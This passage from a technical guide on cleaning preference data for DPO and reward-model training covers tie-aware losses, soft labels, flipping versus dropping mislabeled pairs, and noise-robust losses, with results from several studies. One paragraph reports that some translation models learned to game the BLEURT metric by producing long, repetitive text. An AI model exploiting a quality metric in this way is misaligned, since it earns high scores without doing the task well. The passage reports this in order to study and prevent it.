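Roger Davidson took a different route in 1970, starting from two requirements. The odds of a win for a against a win for b should stay at exp d, as in the Bradley-Terry model, and the chance of a tie should be proportional to the square root of the product of the two winning chances. The three outcomes must then occur in the proportions

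a wins : tie : b wins = exp(d/2) : 2κ : exp(−d/2)

where κ sets how common ties are. Dividing each term by the sum of all three gives its probability. With κ at 1, equal responses again tie half the time. Papers define this parameter differently, so developers shouldn't copy values between them. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026), for example, has a single parameter in place of 2κ.

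| Difference in scores | Bradley-Terry: win, loss | Rao-Kupper (ν = 3): win, tie, loss | Davidson (κ = 1): win, tie, loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50%, 50% | 25%, 50%, 25% | 25%, 50%, 25% |
| 2 | 88%, 12% | 71%, 25%, 4% | 53%, 39%, 7% |
| 4 | 98%, 2% | 95%, 5%, 1% | 78%, 21%, 1% |

As the difference grows, ties disappear faster under the Rao-Kupper model than under Davidson. At a difference of 2, the better response gets 88% of the votes that aren't ties under Davidson, the same as under Bradley-Terry, but 94% under Rao-Kupper.

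Both models use one tie parameter for every pair, which is a strong assumption. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) found that a single parameter couldn't describe how often different chatbots tied, and gave each pair its own parameter by adding a contribution from each chatbot. In preference data, the prompt probably matters too, since two correct answers to a factual question look more alike than two good poems.

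### What a tie label does to the margin

To use either model in DPO, the developer puts the DPO margin m in place of d. The loss is −ln P(a wins) if the label names a as the winner and −ln P(tie) if it records a tie. For Rao-Kupper, the slope of the tie loss is

σ(m + α) − σ(α − m)

The slope is zero when the margin m is zero, and otherwise has the same sign as m. Training moves against the slope, so it always pushes the margin towards zero.

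A soft label has a similar effect without a new model. It replaces the winner with a share q of votes for response a, and the loss becomes

−q ln σ(m) − (1 − q) ln σ(−m)

The slope of the loss with respect to the margin m is σ(m) − q, so the loss is lowest where the predicted share σ(m) equals the soft label q. A soft label of 0.5 moves the margin toward zero. Soft labels can also record a slight preference. For example, three votes out of five give a q of 0.6 and a target margin of 0.41.

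The table shows how hard each loss pushes the margin, with positive numbers meaning a push towards response a.

| Treatment of the pair | Margin of −2 | Margin of 0 | Margin of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary label for a | +0.88 | +0.50 | +0.12 |
| Soft label of one half | +0.38 | 0 | −0.38 |
| Tie, Rao-Kupper (ν = 3) | +0.67 | 0 | −0.67 |
| Tie, Davidson (κ = 1) | +0.23 | 0 | −0.23 |

On a tied pair, then, the tie losses and the soft label differ only in strength. With κ at 1, Davidson's tie loss is exactly twice the soft-label loss at half the margin, apart from a constant. The tie models differ more in how they treat clear pairs. At a margin of 2, Rao-Kupper still gives a clear pair a weight of 0.29, compared with 0.12 in ordinary DPO, because its win probability depends on how far the margin exceeds the threshold. The tie models can also predict how often people will call a tie, which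 a soft label can't. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Guo and colleagues compared their tie losses with a soft label, so their results don't show how much the tie models add.

In DPO, a margin of zero keeps the ratio of two responses' probabilities where the reference model had it, rather than making the responses equally likely. If the model started out ten times as likely to write "Canberra" as "The capital is Canberra", training on the pair as a tie favors keeping that ratio. Tied pairs therefore help hold the model near its starting point.

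### Experiments on translation and summarization

Chen and colleagues tested both tie models with ν set to 3 and κ set to 1. For translation, they had a 7-billion-parameter model translate each Chinese or French sentence into English 32 times, and scored the results with BLEURT, an automatic quality metric. The best and worst translations of each sentence formed a clear pair. The two different translations with the closest scores formed a tied pair, with the slightly higher-scoring one as the winner, so half of the combined training data was ties.

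The summarization experiment used a dataset of human comparisons that recorded no ties. A model was trained with DPO on the whole dataset, and the pair with the smallest margin for each prompt was then treated as tied. This gave about 14,000 tied pairs, or 15% of the dataset.

Adding the tied pairs made ordinary DPO worse on all three tasks, at nearly every level of drift from the starting model. Drift was measured by KL divergence, which compares the probabilities two models give to the same text. The tie-aware versions, trained on the same pairs, did about as well as ordinary DPO trained on the clear pairs alone, and they drifted less.

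One summarization test gives a rough size for the effect. The percentages are win rates against human-written summaries, as judged by a reward model, with β at 0.3.

| Training on clear and tied pairs | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 58.6% |
| Ordinary DPO, labels on tied pairs reversed | 60.9% |
| Rao-Kupper version | 68.0% |
| Davidson version | 68.8% |

Reversing the labels on the tied pairs did no harm, which supports treating them as ties. The win rates come from only 256 summaries, so the two-point gap between the first two rows means little. The gap of about eight or nine points between those rows and the tie-aware versions is harder to attribute to chance.

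Dropping ties had a less visible drawback. Chen and colleagues checked the margins on new translation pairs, with β at 0.1. After ordinary DPO on clear pairs alone, margins on tied pairs averaged 0.7 but had a standard deviation of 13.2, so the model strongly favoured one of two nearly equal translations in many pairs. The Rao-Kupper version had an average of 0.0 and a standard deviation of 1.3. It correctly classified 72% of the tied pairs as ties, compared with 33% for the model trained without ties, but its accuracy on clear pairs was lower, at 75% against 87%.

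Less drift is useful if it stops a model from exploiting the quality metric. Some translation models learned to write long, repetitive text that BLEURT scored highly. On Chinese, the only model to do so was trained with ordinary DPO on clear pairs with β at 0.1, and it had also drifted more than twice as far as any other. Several tie-aware models had the same fault on French, so including tied pairs did not always prevent it.

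All of these ties came from automatic scores. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they had no large dataset in which people had marked ties, and they did not tune the tie parameters.

### TODO's results with different shares of ties

Guo and colleagues independently built a DPO loss on the Rao-Kupper model and called it TODO. In their main experiments they set α to 0.5, so that equal responses tie about 24% of the time. They trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on sets of 20,000 UltraFeedback pairs, up to 30% of which had equal GPT-4 scores. The table gives the average over six tests of knowledge and reasoning. Before preference training, Mistral averaged 69.3 and Llama 71.1.

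| Share of ties | Mistral, DPO | Mistral, TODO | Llama, DPO | Llama, TODO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 66.2 | 71.0 | 70.8 | 71.0 |
| 10% | 70.6 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 70.9 |
| 20% | 70.8 | 71.2 | 70.4 | 71.0 |
| 30% | 65.6 | 67.4 | 70.5 | 71.1 |

TODO is ahead in every row, but this is weak evidence for tie labels. Its biggest lead, 4.8 points, comes from data without ties, where the methods differ only in the threshold a winner must clear. On Mistral, ordinary DPO did better with 10% or 20% ties than with none, and both methods fell sharply at 30%. These swings look more like unstable training than an effect of ties. On Llama, TODO leads by 0.2 to 0.6 points and at best matches the model before preference training.

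A test with human votes from Chatbot Arena is more directly relevant. When ties made up 17% of the training data, DPO's accuracy at predicting the winner of new pairs fell from 77.5% to 76.3%, while TODO's rose from 76.8% to 78.5%. The changes are small, but they are in the direction we would expect from Chen and colleagues' results.

TODO worked about equally well with a threshold α between 0.1 and 0.5, but training diverged on three of four datasets when α was 1.2. Chen and colleagues used 1.1 without divergence. The difference is probably due to β, which was 0.01 for TODO and at least 0.1 in most of Chen and colleagues' runs. Reaching a margin of 1.1 takes a relative change in log-probability of 11 when β is 0.1, and 110 when it is 0.01.

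### Training on near-ties without comparing the responses

Pang and colleagues argue against dropping near-ties for a different reason. Even if the comparison is worthless, the responses may still be good examples. Their method, MixDPO, first runs DPO on the clear pairs, in order from the largest rating gap to the smallest. It then runs supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses from the remaining pairs, which can't cause displacement because it doesn't use the rejected responses.

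They set aside 7,387 UltraFeedback pairs with a rating gap below 0.5, about 12% of the dataset. Guo and colleagues found exactly equal scores in almost the same share of pairs, so nearly all of the pairs set aside were probably ties in GPT-4's ratings. In a tie, the "chosen" label is arbitrary, which does no harm here if both responses are good.

The length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 9.4% with DPO to 14.4% with MixDPO for Llama 3 8B, and from 5.1% to 7.7% for Mistral 7B. Stopping after the DPO stage, which amounts to dropping the near-ties, gave a lower length-adjusted win rate than continuing with fine-tuning. Pang and colleagues think the fine-tuning stage counteracts DPO's tendency to produce responses that are too long. On Arena-Hard, however, Llama's win rate fell from 20.4% to 16.6%.

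The gain also depended heavily on which pairs went into the last stage. Raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 1 moved 18,653 pairs into fine-tuning and reduced the win rate to 6.5%, below ordinary DPO. A cut-off of 1.5 gave 3.8%. Choosing the pairs by reward-model margin instead of GPT-4's ratings gave 7.1%. Swapping the closest tenth of the pairs with the next closest, to simulate rating errors, gave 8.7%. A developer trying this should start with a small set of confirmed near-ties and check that both responses are worth imitating.

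### Giving near-ties less weight

A developer can down-weight a near-tie by multiplying its loss by the gap between the two responses' ratings. A pair with a gap of 0.5 then counts a sixth as much as one with a gap of 3, and a pair with no gap has zero weight. This method requires ratings, which annotators may give inconsistently.

In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) avoid ratings by asking which of two pairs shows the stronger preference. Their loss trains only the stronger pair, whose margin must exceed the weaker pair's current margin. If a developer matches pairs at random, a pair stronger than 90% of the others is trained in about 90% of its comparisons, and a pair stronger than only 10% is trained in about 10%. A near-tie's margin therefore serves mostly as the threshold for other pairs.

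The study compared random matching with training on every pair equally often. When UltraFeedback's scores determined which preference was stronger, training on every pair equally often gave the best accuracy at picking the preferred response in test pairs, about 8 percentage points above the nearest baseline, but random matching produced better writing. The study concludes that improving accuracy on weak preferences at the expense of strong ones can lower the quality of what a model writes. So it makes sense to give near-ties less weight when training a language model to write, and more when training it to tell close responses apart.

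A tie label or a soft label of one half holds a pair's margin near zero. Lowering the pair's weight to zero instead leaves the margin unconstrained, so training on other pairs can push it far from zero, as it did in Chen and colleagues' translation test.

### How common ties are, and what causes them

| Data | What counts as a tie | Share |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, all 383,000 pairs | Equal GPT-4 scores | 17.0% |
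| UltraFeedback, version with one pair per prompt | Equal GPT-4 scores | 12.1% |
| Chatbot Arena conversations | User votes, with "both are bad" not separated | 29.4% |
| Chatbot Arena, median pair of models | User votes | 11.4% |
| Chatbot Arena, median for closely matched models | User votes | 21.1% |

The first three rows come from Guo and colleagues, and the last two come from *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*. Counting equal scores as ties overstates the number of true ties. Landesberg's experiment with GPT-5, for instance, showed that a direct comparison can often find the better of two responses with the same score.

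In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied three datasets from Chatbot Arena and found that draws depended more on the question than on whether the two models were equally good. GPT-4.1 rated 3,000 questions from 0 to 5 for difficulty and subjectivity. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on the easiest questions and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones. The gap between the models' overall ratings had little effect, except that draws were 4% to 11% less likely for the most unequal tenth of pairings. Ignoring draws when updating the models' ratings also made later predictions slightly more accurate.

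Tang and colleagues probably count "both are bad" votes as draws, though they don't say so. They sort every vote into a win, a loss or a draw, and draws make up roughly 30–40% of each dataset. In the study of Chatbot Arena voters' rising standards, plain ties and "both are bad" votes together made up a similar share, 35.7%. If Tang and colleagues' draws include both kinds of vote, true ties may be even more concentrated on easy questions than the ratio of 1.37 suggests, because easy questions should produce pairs of good answers and hard ones pairs of bad answers.

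Pooling may also help explain why *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* found that closely matched models did tie more often. Its lower tie rates suggest it counted only plain ties. It also measured closeness by how evenly voters split between two particular models, whereas Tang and colleagues used the gap in overall ratings.

### When dropping is enough

If the aim is to train a language model to write better answers and clear pairs are plentiful, dropping near-ties is usually enough. Chen and colleagues' models trained only on clear pairs performed as well as their tie-aware models, and they note that the Llama 3 developers also discarded pairs with similar responses. Dropping near-ties loses less than dropping pairs with two bad responses, because near-ties tend to come from prompts that models already answer well.

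A tie label is worth using when annotators or AI judges were already offered a tie option, since using their answers then requires only a change of loss function. It is also useful for a reward model that will score close responses or flag suspect pairs, because a model trained without ties tends to predict strong preferences even when responses are about equally good. Tie labels can also correct a bias in the clear pairs. For example, if the longer response wins in most of them, keeping tied pairs of unequal length teaches the model that length alone doesn't make a response better.

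Collecting forced choices to prove that two responses are tied is rarely worth the money. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* gives a rule of about 2.63/δ² votes for a 90% chance of distinguishing a preference of 50% + δ from an even split. For a 55% preference, that is 1,052 votes, or about $705 at the $0.67 per judgment quoted earlier. Asking five people and giving them a tie option costs $3.35. If they also record how strongly they prefer a response, the developer can check that they aren't divided over the pair before labeling it a tie.

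## Wrong labels: flip or drop

A mislabeled pair has a clear winner, so flipping its label produces a sound comparison. But developers usually don't know exactly which labels are wrong. They have a group of flagged pairs in which some labels are wrong, some are right, and some pairs have no better response. Unless people check every pair, developers treat the whole group the same way.

### The break-even rule

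Suppose that, out of 100 flagged pairs, W have wrong labels, R have right labels, and N have no true direction because they are near-ties, have ill-posed prompts or contain two equally bad responses. Count a right label as a gain of 1 and a wrong label as a loss of 1. A pair with no direction costs h whichever way its label points, because the model learns an accident either way. The three treatments then score

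- Keep: R − W − hN
- Flip: W − R − hN
- Drop: 0

Flipping the labels is better than keeping them whenever wrong labels outnumber right ones. Flipping is better than dropping the pairs only if wrong labels outnumber right ones by more than hN. The table uses h = 0.5.

| Flagged group | Wrong | Right | No direction | Keep | Flip | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly wrong labels (invented) | 80 | 10 | 10 | −75 | +65 | 0 |
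| Mixed (Min and colleagues' check of HH) | 47 | 38 | 15 | −16.5 | +1.5 | 0 |
| Mostly poor prompts (invented) | 30 | 30 | 40 | −20 | −20 | 0 |

The mixed group is the 100 pairs that influence functions ranked as most harmful. Wrong labels are its largest category, but flipping all 100 labels is barely better than dropping the pairs.

Counting gains and losses equally probably overstates the benefit of flipping. Once a model has learned the right order from other data, another correct label adds little, while DPO gives a wrong label a high weight. If a correct label gains only 0.5, flipping scores +25 for the group of mostly wrong labels and −22 for the mixed group.

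### Early experiments with flipping and filtering

Wang and colleagues sorted HH's training pairs into tenths by preference strength. Reward models trained on either of the two lowest tenths did worse than guessing, but accuracy on validation pairs improved when the researchers flipped the labels in those tenths and trained again. Models trained on the next two tenths were about 50% accurate, and flipping can't help there because reversing their choices would leave accuracy at about 50%.

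The sorting explains part of this, as it did with the original result, because flipping makes the pairs agree with the rest of HH whether or not the old labels were wrong.

The researchers also trained reward models on the full dataset with the suspect labels flipped. Ordinary training did better than flipping on validation pairs with their original labels, although its accuracy peaked at around 4,500 steps and then fell. Flipping gave steadier and generally better results on pairs that GPT-4 had relabeled, and on pairs where GPT-4 agreed with the original label. Wang and colleagues conclude that the ordinary reward model was fitting the errors in HH. That is plausible, but the case for flipping then depends on trusting GPT-4 over the original labelers.

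Flipping the labels also helped in reinforcement learning. Without the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, a language model trained with the ordinary reward model drifted rapidly and erratically late in training, while one trained with the flipped-label reward model drifted at a steady rate. GPT-4 judged the second model clearly better on 100 harmful prompts and somewhat better on 100 ordinary ones.

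These experiments compare flipping with keeping the labels, so they don't show whether dropping the pairs would have worked as well. Wang and colleagues recommend flipping only if a developer can identify the bad pairs accurately, and their GPT-4 check suggests that accuracy declines quickly. If GPT-4's verdicts were all correct, flipping would score +67 on the 500 weakest validation pairs, about 3% of the validation set, but −9 on pairs near zero strength, even before counting near-ties. A developer who flipped every pair with a negative mean margin, about a quarter of HH, would flip many of these near-zero pairs.

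In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) measured how much wrong labels hurt. They treated a large reward model's scores as the truth, labeled pairs based on those scores, and added errors to the labels. They then used DPO to train T5-Large, a 770-million-parameter model, on summaries and helpful dialogue, and measured how often the trained model's response scored higher than the starting model's.

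When fewer than 30% of the labels were wrong, each extra 10 percentage points of errors lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped when 45% of the labels were wrong, but did harm when the labels were completely random. The model is small and old by current standards, so the exact figures probably don't apply to newer models.

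Gao and colleagues created the errors in three ways: flipping labels at random, flipping them more often when the two scores were close, and adding random noise to the scores. All three did similar damage at the same error rate, but filtering affected them differently. The filter kept pairs with a large difference in true scores. Although it discarded more than half the data at a confidence threshold of 0.8, it still improved results when the errors clustered among close pairs. It did not help with random flips, which are as common among pairs with a clear winner as among near-ties. Very strict thresholds made results worse because they left too little data.

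The study did not test flipping, but its focus on the error rate suggests a stricter criterion than the break-even rule. Suppose 10,000 of 100,000 labels are wrong, and a detector flags 10,000 pairs, of which 6,000 are wrongly labeled.

| Treatment | Pairs left | Wrong labels left | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | 100,000 | 10,000 | 10% |
| Flip | 100,000 | 8,000 | 8% |
| Drop | 90,000 | 4,000 | 4.4% |

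Flipping leaves a lower error rate than dropping only if the flipped labels are more accurate than the unflagged ones. Here, more than 95.6% of the flips would have to be right. The break-even rule requires only more than half, because under it each correct flip counts as an extra useful pair. That rule therefore suits a developer who is short of data, while the error rate is a better guide for one who has plenty.

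### Flipping some pairs and removing others

Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, used the human audit of HH to design a mixed treatment, Source-Aware Cleaning. It treats pairs according to how many of eight reward models agree with the label:

1. Flip the label if none agree, since most clear labeling mistakes were in this group.
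2. Remove the pair if one to three agree and it comes from the harmlessness part of HH, where pairs of two bad responses were common.
3. Keep everything else, including pairs on which people differ because of taste.

This flips about 7% of the dataset and removes about 8%, based on the shares reported for each part of HH. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B with DPO on the cleaned dataset and on several simpler versions, then scored the models' responses with a reward model that was not used in the cleaning.

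| Treatment of HH | Average reward |
|---|---|
| No cleaning | 5.30 |
| Drop pairs with zero votes | 5.49 |
| Flip pairs with zero votes | 6.00 |
| Drop pairs with zero to three votes | 7.14 |
| Source-Aware Cleaning | 7.32 |
| Flip pairs with zero to three votes | 7.40 |

On its own, flipping the zero-vote pairs raised the reward by 0.70. Source-Aware Cleaning makes the same flips and also removes the low-vote harmlessness pairs. The removal added another 1.32, about two-thirds of the total gain.

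The last row complicates this result. Flipping all the low-vote pairs worked slightly better than removing those that came from the harmlessness data, although the audit had found many pairs there in which both responses were bad. Flipping such a pair should only teach the model the other failure. The grading model may favor the same responses as the committee, in which case flipping a label to match the committee would raise the score even if neither response is acceptable. GPT-4o ranked the methods differently. It judged the model from Source-Aware Cleaning at least as good as the uncleaned one on 77% of 100 prompts, the highest rate of any method.

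Yeh and colleagues also report that the DPO model trained on uncleaned HH predicted 72% of the labels in HH's test set, while the one trained on cleaned data predicted 83% of the labels in a cleaned test set. But cleaning makes the test easier whether or not the model has improved, because it removes contested pairs and makes other labels match the committee.

Flipping did better than removal only when a committee of outside models chose the pairs. With the study's three other detectors, removal gave the higher average reward: 7.22 against 6.96 for flipping when a single reward model flagged the pairs, 6.53 against 5.86 with GPT-4o, and 5.80 against 5.41 with eight models trained on HH itself.

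### PrefCleanBench

Yeh and Li ran a broader comparison in 2025. Their benchmark, PrefCleanBench, applies 13 cleaning methods to four datasets: HH, UltraFeedback, HelpSteer2 and PKU-SafeRLHF. PKU-SafeRLHF contains harmful prompts, and its labels come from people and AI together.

Five of the detectors have one version that removes the flagged pairs and another that flips them. The other three methods only remove pairs. One filters by the chosen response's IFD, and the other two keep 6,000 prompts chosen for complexity or variety. For each version of the data, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on the chosen responses and then ran DPO. The table gives the average score from a reward model that was not used in the cleaning, with removal first and flipping second.

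| Method | HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| GPT-4o judge | 6.11 / 5.77 | 4.19 / 3.99 | 6.93 / 5.75 | 5.66 / 5.30 |
| Lowest margins | 6.33 / 5.25 | 3.89 / 4.11 | 6.48 / 6.13 | 6.53 / 5.21 |
| All six reward models oppose the label | 6.28 / 6.84 | 4.05 / 4.02 | 3.27 / 3.20 | 5.21 / 5.37 |
| Most of the six oppose the label | 7.29 / 7.01 | 4.25 / 4.03 | 8.48 / 3.18 | 6.83 / 5.46 |
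| Difference in IFD | 5.82 / 5.33 | 3.99 / 4.07 | 7.11 / 5.23 | 6.75 / 5.50 |
| IFD of the chosen response | 3.97 | 3.84 | 6.24 | 5.83 |
| Most complex prompts | 6.72 | 4.00 | 7.03 | 6.52 |
| Most varied prompts | 6.77 | 3.91 | 7.17 | 6.68 |

Removal scored higher than flipping in 16 of the 20 direct comparisons. It beat the uncleaned data in 13 of the 20, while flipping did so in three. Two other reward models rescored the responses, and each scored removal higher in 15 of the 20. When GPT-4o compared the responses with those of the model trained on uncleaned data, removal had the higher win rate in 14 cases and flipping in five, with one tie. Each win rate comes from 200 prompts, so a difference of a few percentage points means little.

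The clearest exception is the unanimous vote on HH, where flipping scored 6.84 and removal 6.28. Source-Aware Cleaning also found an advantage for flipping zero-vote pairs.

Yeh and Li attribute the general pattern to the poor prompts they found among flagged HelpSteer2 pairs. The 50 unflagged pairs they read for comparison mostly had clear prompts. Some of the flagged labels were also correct, so flipping them introduced new errors. The flagged pairs resemble the group of mostly poor prompts in the break-even table, for which dropping is the only treatment that does no harm.

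Two features of the benchmark make removal look especially good. First, the initial training stage teaches the model to imitate the chosen responses, so after a bad flip the model learns to write the worse response and then learns in DPO to prefer it. Second, dropping sound pairs seems to do little harm in this setup. The methods that kept 6,000 prompts used less than 4% of HH and still beat training on the full dataset. Dropping sound pairs would do more harm to a model that needs every available pair.

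Majority-vote removal also usually helped in other settings. It raised the reward in 30 of 32 comparisons with uncleaned data across eight training methods, and in 11 of 16 with DPO on four other base models. The researchers didn't repeat the flipping experiments in these settings, so the evidence against flipping comes from one base model and one training method.

How much to remove is less certain. For the two detectors that need a cut-off, Yeh and Li tried removing 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the pairs and concluded that the best share is between 20% and 30%, but the average rewards don't support a single range. The best cut-off was 10% in four of the eight combinations of detector and dataset. On UltraFeedback, removing more low-margin pairs steadily lowered the reward, from 4.11 with the uncleaned data to 3.99 at 10% and 3.73 at 40%.

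### Does the detector's precision explain the results?

A detector's precision is the share of the pairs it flags that have wrong labels. If flipping fails because precision is low, it should do better when all six reward models oppose a label than when only most of them do. The table gives the reward after flipping minus the reward after removal.

| Dataset | All six oppose the label | Most of the six oppose it |
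|---|---|---|
| HH | +0.56 | −0.28 |
| UltraFeedback | −0.03 | −0.23 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | −0.07 | −5.30 |
| HelpSteer2 | +0.16 | −1.38 |

With the stricter rule, the results favour flipping on all four datasets, as expected from its higher precision. Part of the change may come from the rule flagging fewer pairs, which makes the choice between flipping and dropping matter less.

The uncleaned results are harder to explain this way. If most of the unanimously opposed labels were wrong, removing them should improve the model. It did on HH, but it made the model slightly worse on UltraFeedback and much worse on PKU-SafeRLHF and HelpSteer2. Flipping beat removal on HelpSteer2, but both did badly.

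The same committee could have different precision on different datasets, because precision depends on the share of labels that are wrong. Suppose the committee unanimously opposes 60% of wrong labels and 3% of right ones. If 15% of all labels are wrong, 78% of the flagged ones are wrong. If only 5% are wrong, that falls to 51%, and flipping does almost as much harm as good. HH has one judgment per pair and many clear mistakes, so flipping is likely to work there.

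Precision alone still can't explain the results on PKU-SafeRLHF, the dataset with the largest gap between removal and flipping. With majority votes, the reward was 8.48 after removal and 3.18 after flipping. But removing only the unanimously opposed pairs also gave a low reward, 3.27, about half the uncleaned score. The majority rule removes all of those pairs and others, yet it gave the best result on the dataset. The other two reward models also rated the three low-scoring models far below the uncleaned one, so the drop isn't specific to one reward model, and something other than flipping must be able to cause it.

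Unstable training is one possible explanation. On HelpSteer2, removing the 10% of pairs with the lowest margins reduced the reward from 6.51 to 5.66, but removing 20% resulted in 6.53. The benchmark doesn't include a measure of how much results vary between repeated training runs, but a comparison with the earlier study gives a rough idea. Both used Llama 3 8B, trained on HH with DPO, and the same reward model for grading. The model trained on uncleaned data scored 5.30 in one and 6.00 in the other. That difference of 0.70 is as large as the gain from flipping zero-vote pairs in the earlier study.

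The two studies also got opposite results from flipping a wider group of HH pairs. Flipping beat removal by 0.26 when at least five of eight reward models scored the rejected response higher, but lost to it by 0.28 when at least four of six did. Both differences are too small to settle the question. The larger and more consistent losses from flipping, such as those on HelpSteer2 with four of the five detectors, are better evidence.

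### A case where flipping worked

The strongest evidence for flipping comes from a direct comparison with dropping. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40 million preference pairs from public datasets and kept 26 million after cleaning. They trained one 8-billion-parameter reward model on the 26 million, and another on the same data plus flipped pairs from the 14 million they had discarded.

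| Benchmark | Discarded pairs dropped | Flipped pairs added |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 96.4 | 97.8 |
| RewardBench 2 | 84.1 | 86.5 |
| PPE Preference | 77.3 | 79.8 |
| PPE Correctness | 83.4 | 87.2 |
| RMB | 86.4 | 89.3 |
| RM-Bench | 92.8 | 96.0 |
| JudgeBench | 80.0 | 83.4 |
| Average | 85.8 | 88.6 |

Flipping helped on every benchmark. In an earlier version with 16 million pairs, it also helped at every stage of the cleaning. More data alone probably doesn't explain these gains, because adding 12 million uncleaned pairs in that version did not improve on the first small model.

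The quality of the checks probably matters most. Liu and colleagues say that people or language models considered the rejected response better in the flipped pairs. The researchers first showed the language models similar pairs that people had already checked, then had several models judge each pair repeatedly and combined the judgments. This process gives more evidence for a flip than a low margin or a vote among reward models.

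Other experiments in the study support this explanation. Filtering one batch of data with language models alone raised the average benchmark score by only 0.1 points, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. In a separate test, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses improved the score by 0.4 points, while those who also had written criteria for each pair, a search engine and tools for checking code improved it by 3.2.

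Bad flips may also harm a reward model less than a language model. A reward model only learns to compare responses, whereas the models in PrefCleanBench were first trained to write the responses labeled as chosen. If a flipped pair contains two bad responses, the language model is trained to reproduce one of them.

### Errors with a common cause

A software bug, a swapped column or a misread instruction can reverse many labels at once. In these cases the developer can find the cause instead of guessing pair by pair.

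UltraFeedback contained such a bug. The Hugging Face staff member dvilasuero describes it in the documentation for Notus, a 7-billion-parameter model. The Notus developers sorted the chosen responses by rating and read some of those at the top. Many had the maximum overall score of 10 but a highly negative written critique. The developers reported the bug and narrowed the problem down to about 2,000 examples.

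This kind of error is worse than random noise because it gives the highest score to some of the worst responses. A bad response with a 10 will be labeled better than almost anything paired with it. Reading the critiques exposed the problem because they recorded the same judgments as the scores, and the two did not match.

The developers discarded the overall score, averaged GPT-4's separate ratings for qualities such as helpfulness and truthfulness, and used the averages to reselect the best response rather than flip the affected labels. Recomputing is safer than flipping when a prompt has more than two responses, as in UltraFeedback. If the false 10 should have been a low score, the best response may be one that was never in the pair, and flipping would make the rejected response the preferred one even if it was also poor.

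The new scores changed the chosen response in about half of the cases. The bug can explain only a small part of these changes, since 2,000 examples are about 3% of UltraFeedback's roughly 61,000 prompts. Most of them must come from using a different measure of quality. Notus followed Zephyr-7B-beta's training recipe, with DPO on the new labels, and beat that model on AlpacaEval. That result shows the new labels worked well as a whole, but it doesn't isolate the effect of fixing the bug.

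When labels are reversed and each prompt has only two responses, flipping a whole batch can be the right repair. Suppose one annotator read the rating scale backwards and labeled 2,000 pairs. The developer has people recheck 50 of them and finds 45 wrong labels, three right ones and two near-ties. Per 100 pairs, flipping scores 90 for the wrong labels, minus 6 for the right ones and 2 for the near-ties, or +82. The true share of wrong labels is probably between 79% and 96%, and flipping is clearly the better choice even at 79%. The developer should still confirm the cause, because an annotator with unusual tastes could produce some of the same disagreements.

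A consistent pattern can also reflect a choice of values. *Helpful or Safe?* notes that UltraFeedback scores helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following separately, while the version commonly used for DPO training reduces these scores to one winner per prompt. When the more helpful response is less safe, the label must favour one quality over the other. A developer who wants a more cautious model may prefer the opposite label on such pairs, but should treat the change as a new policy and apply it to all similar pairs. Flipping only the pairs a detector flags would leave the dataset with two conflicting policies.

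### Measuring precision and recall

None of these cleaning experiments had a large set of verified labels, so they couldn't directly measure their detectors' precision or recall (the share of all wrong labels that a detector finds). Yeh and Li suggest building a benchmark with some human-verified labels.

Developers can estimate both figures for their own data. Suppose a detector flags 8,000 of 100,000 pairs. People check 200 flagged pairs and find 130 wrong labels, so precision is about 65% and about 5,200 of the flagged pairs have wrong labels. They also check 200 of the other 92,000 pairs and find six wrong labels, or 3%. This suggests the detector missed about 2,760 wrong labels, so recall is about 5,200/7,960, or 65%.

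The recall estimate is much less certain. Six errors in 200 are compatible with a true error rate of about 1.4% to 6.4%, so recall could be anywhere from 47% to 80%. A precise estimate requires a much larger sample of unflagged pairs.

Precision alone isn't enough to choose between flipping and dropping, because the remaining 35% could be pairs with right labels or pairs with no direction. With h at 0.5, flipping scores +30 per 100 pairs if all of the remaining 35 have right labels and +47.5 if none do. A benchmark of verified pairs should therefore record near-ties, ill-posed prompts and both-bad pairs separately, as the re-annotation form does. It should also include several datasets, since a detector that is precise on HH may not be precise on HelpSteer2.

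A developer may be able to afford to check every pair in a small flagged group. About 11,400 of HH's training pairs have a committee vote of zero, and five judgments on each, at $0.67 per judgment, would cost about $38,000. The developer could then flip the labels confirmed to be wrong, keep the correct ones and handle the remaining pairs according to their defects.

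## Training losses that allow for bad pairs

Even careful checking misses some wrong labels among the pairs that no detector flags. Several research groups have tried changing the training loss to allow for wrong labels instead of changing the data. This can work well for randomly mislabeled pairs, but no loss can supply a passage missing from the prompt or replace a bad response, so developers still need to diagnose bad pairs.

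### One flip rate for the whole dataset

In the simplest noise model, every pair has a correct label, and each label is flipped at random with the same probability ε, the flip rate. The ordinary DPO loss at margin m is L(m) = −ln σ(m), so L(−m) is the loss the pair would have with the opposite label.

Label smoothing mixes the two:

smoothed loss = (1 − ε)L(m) + εL(−m)

Eric Mitchell proposed this for DPO in 2023 and called it conservative DPO, or cDPO. It amounts to giving every pair a soft label of 1 − ε. With ε at 20%, the loss is lowest at a margin of 1.39, where the preferred response has a predicted 80% chance of winning.

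Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, subtract the second term instead of adding it:

robust loss = [(1 − ε)L(m) − εL(−m)] / (1 − 2ε)

On average, this loss equals the ordinary loss on correct labels. Let m be the margin under the correct label. The record shows that label with probability 1 − ε and the opposite one with probability ε, so the expected loss is

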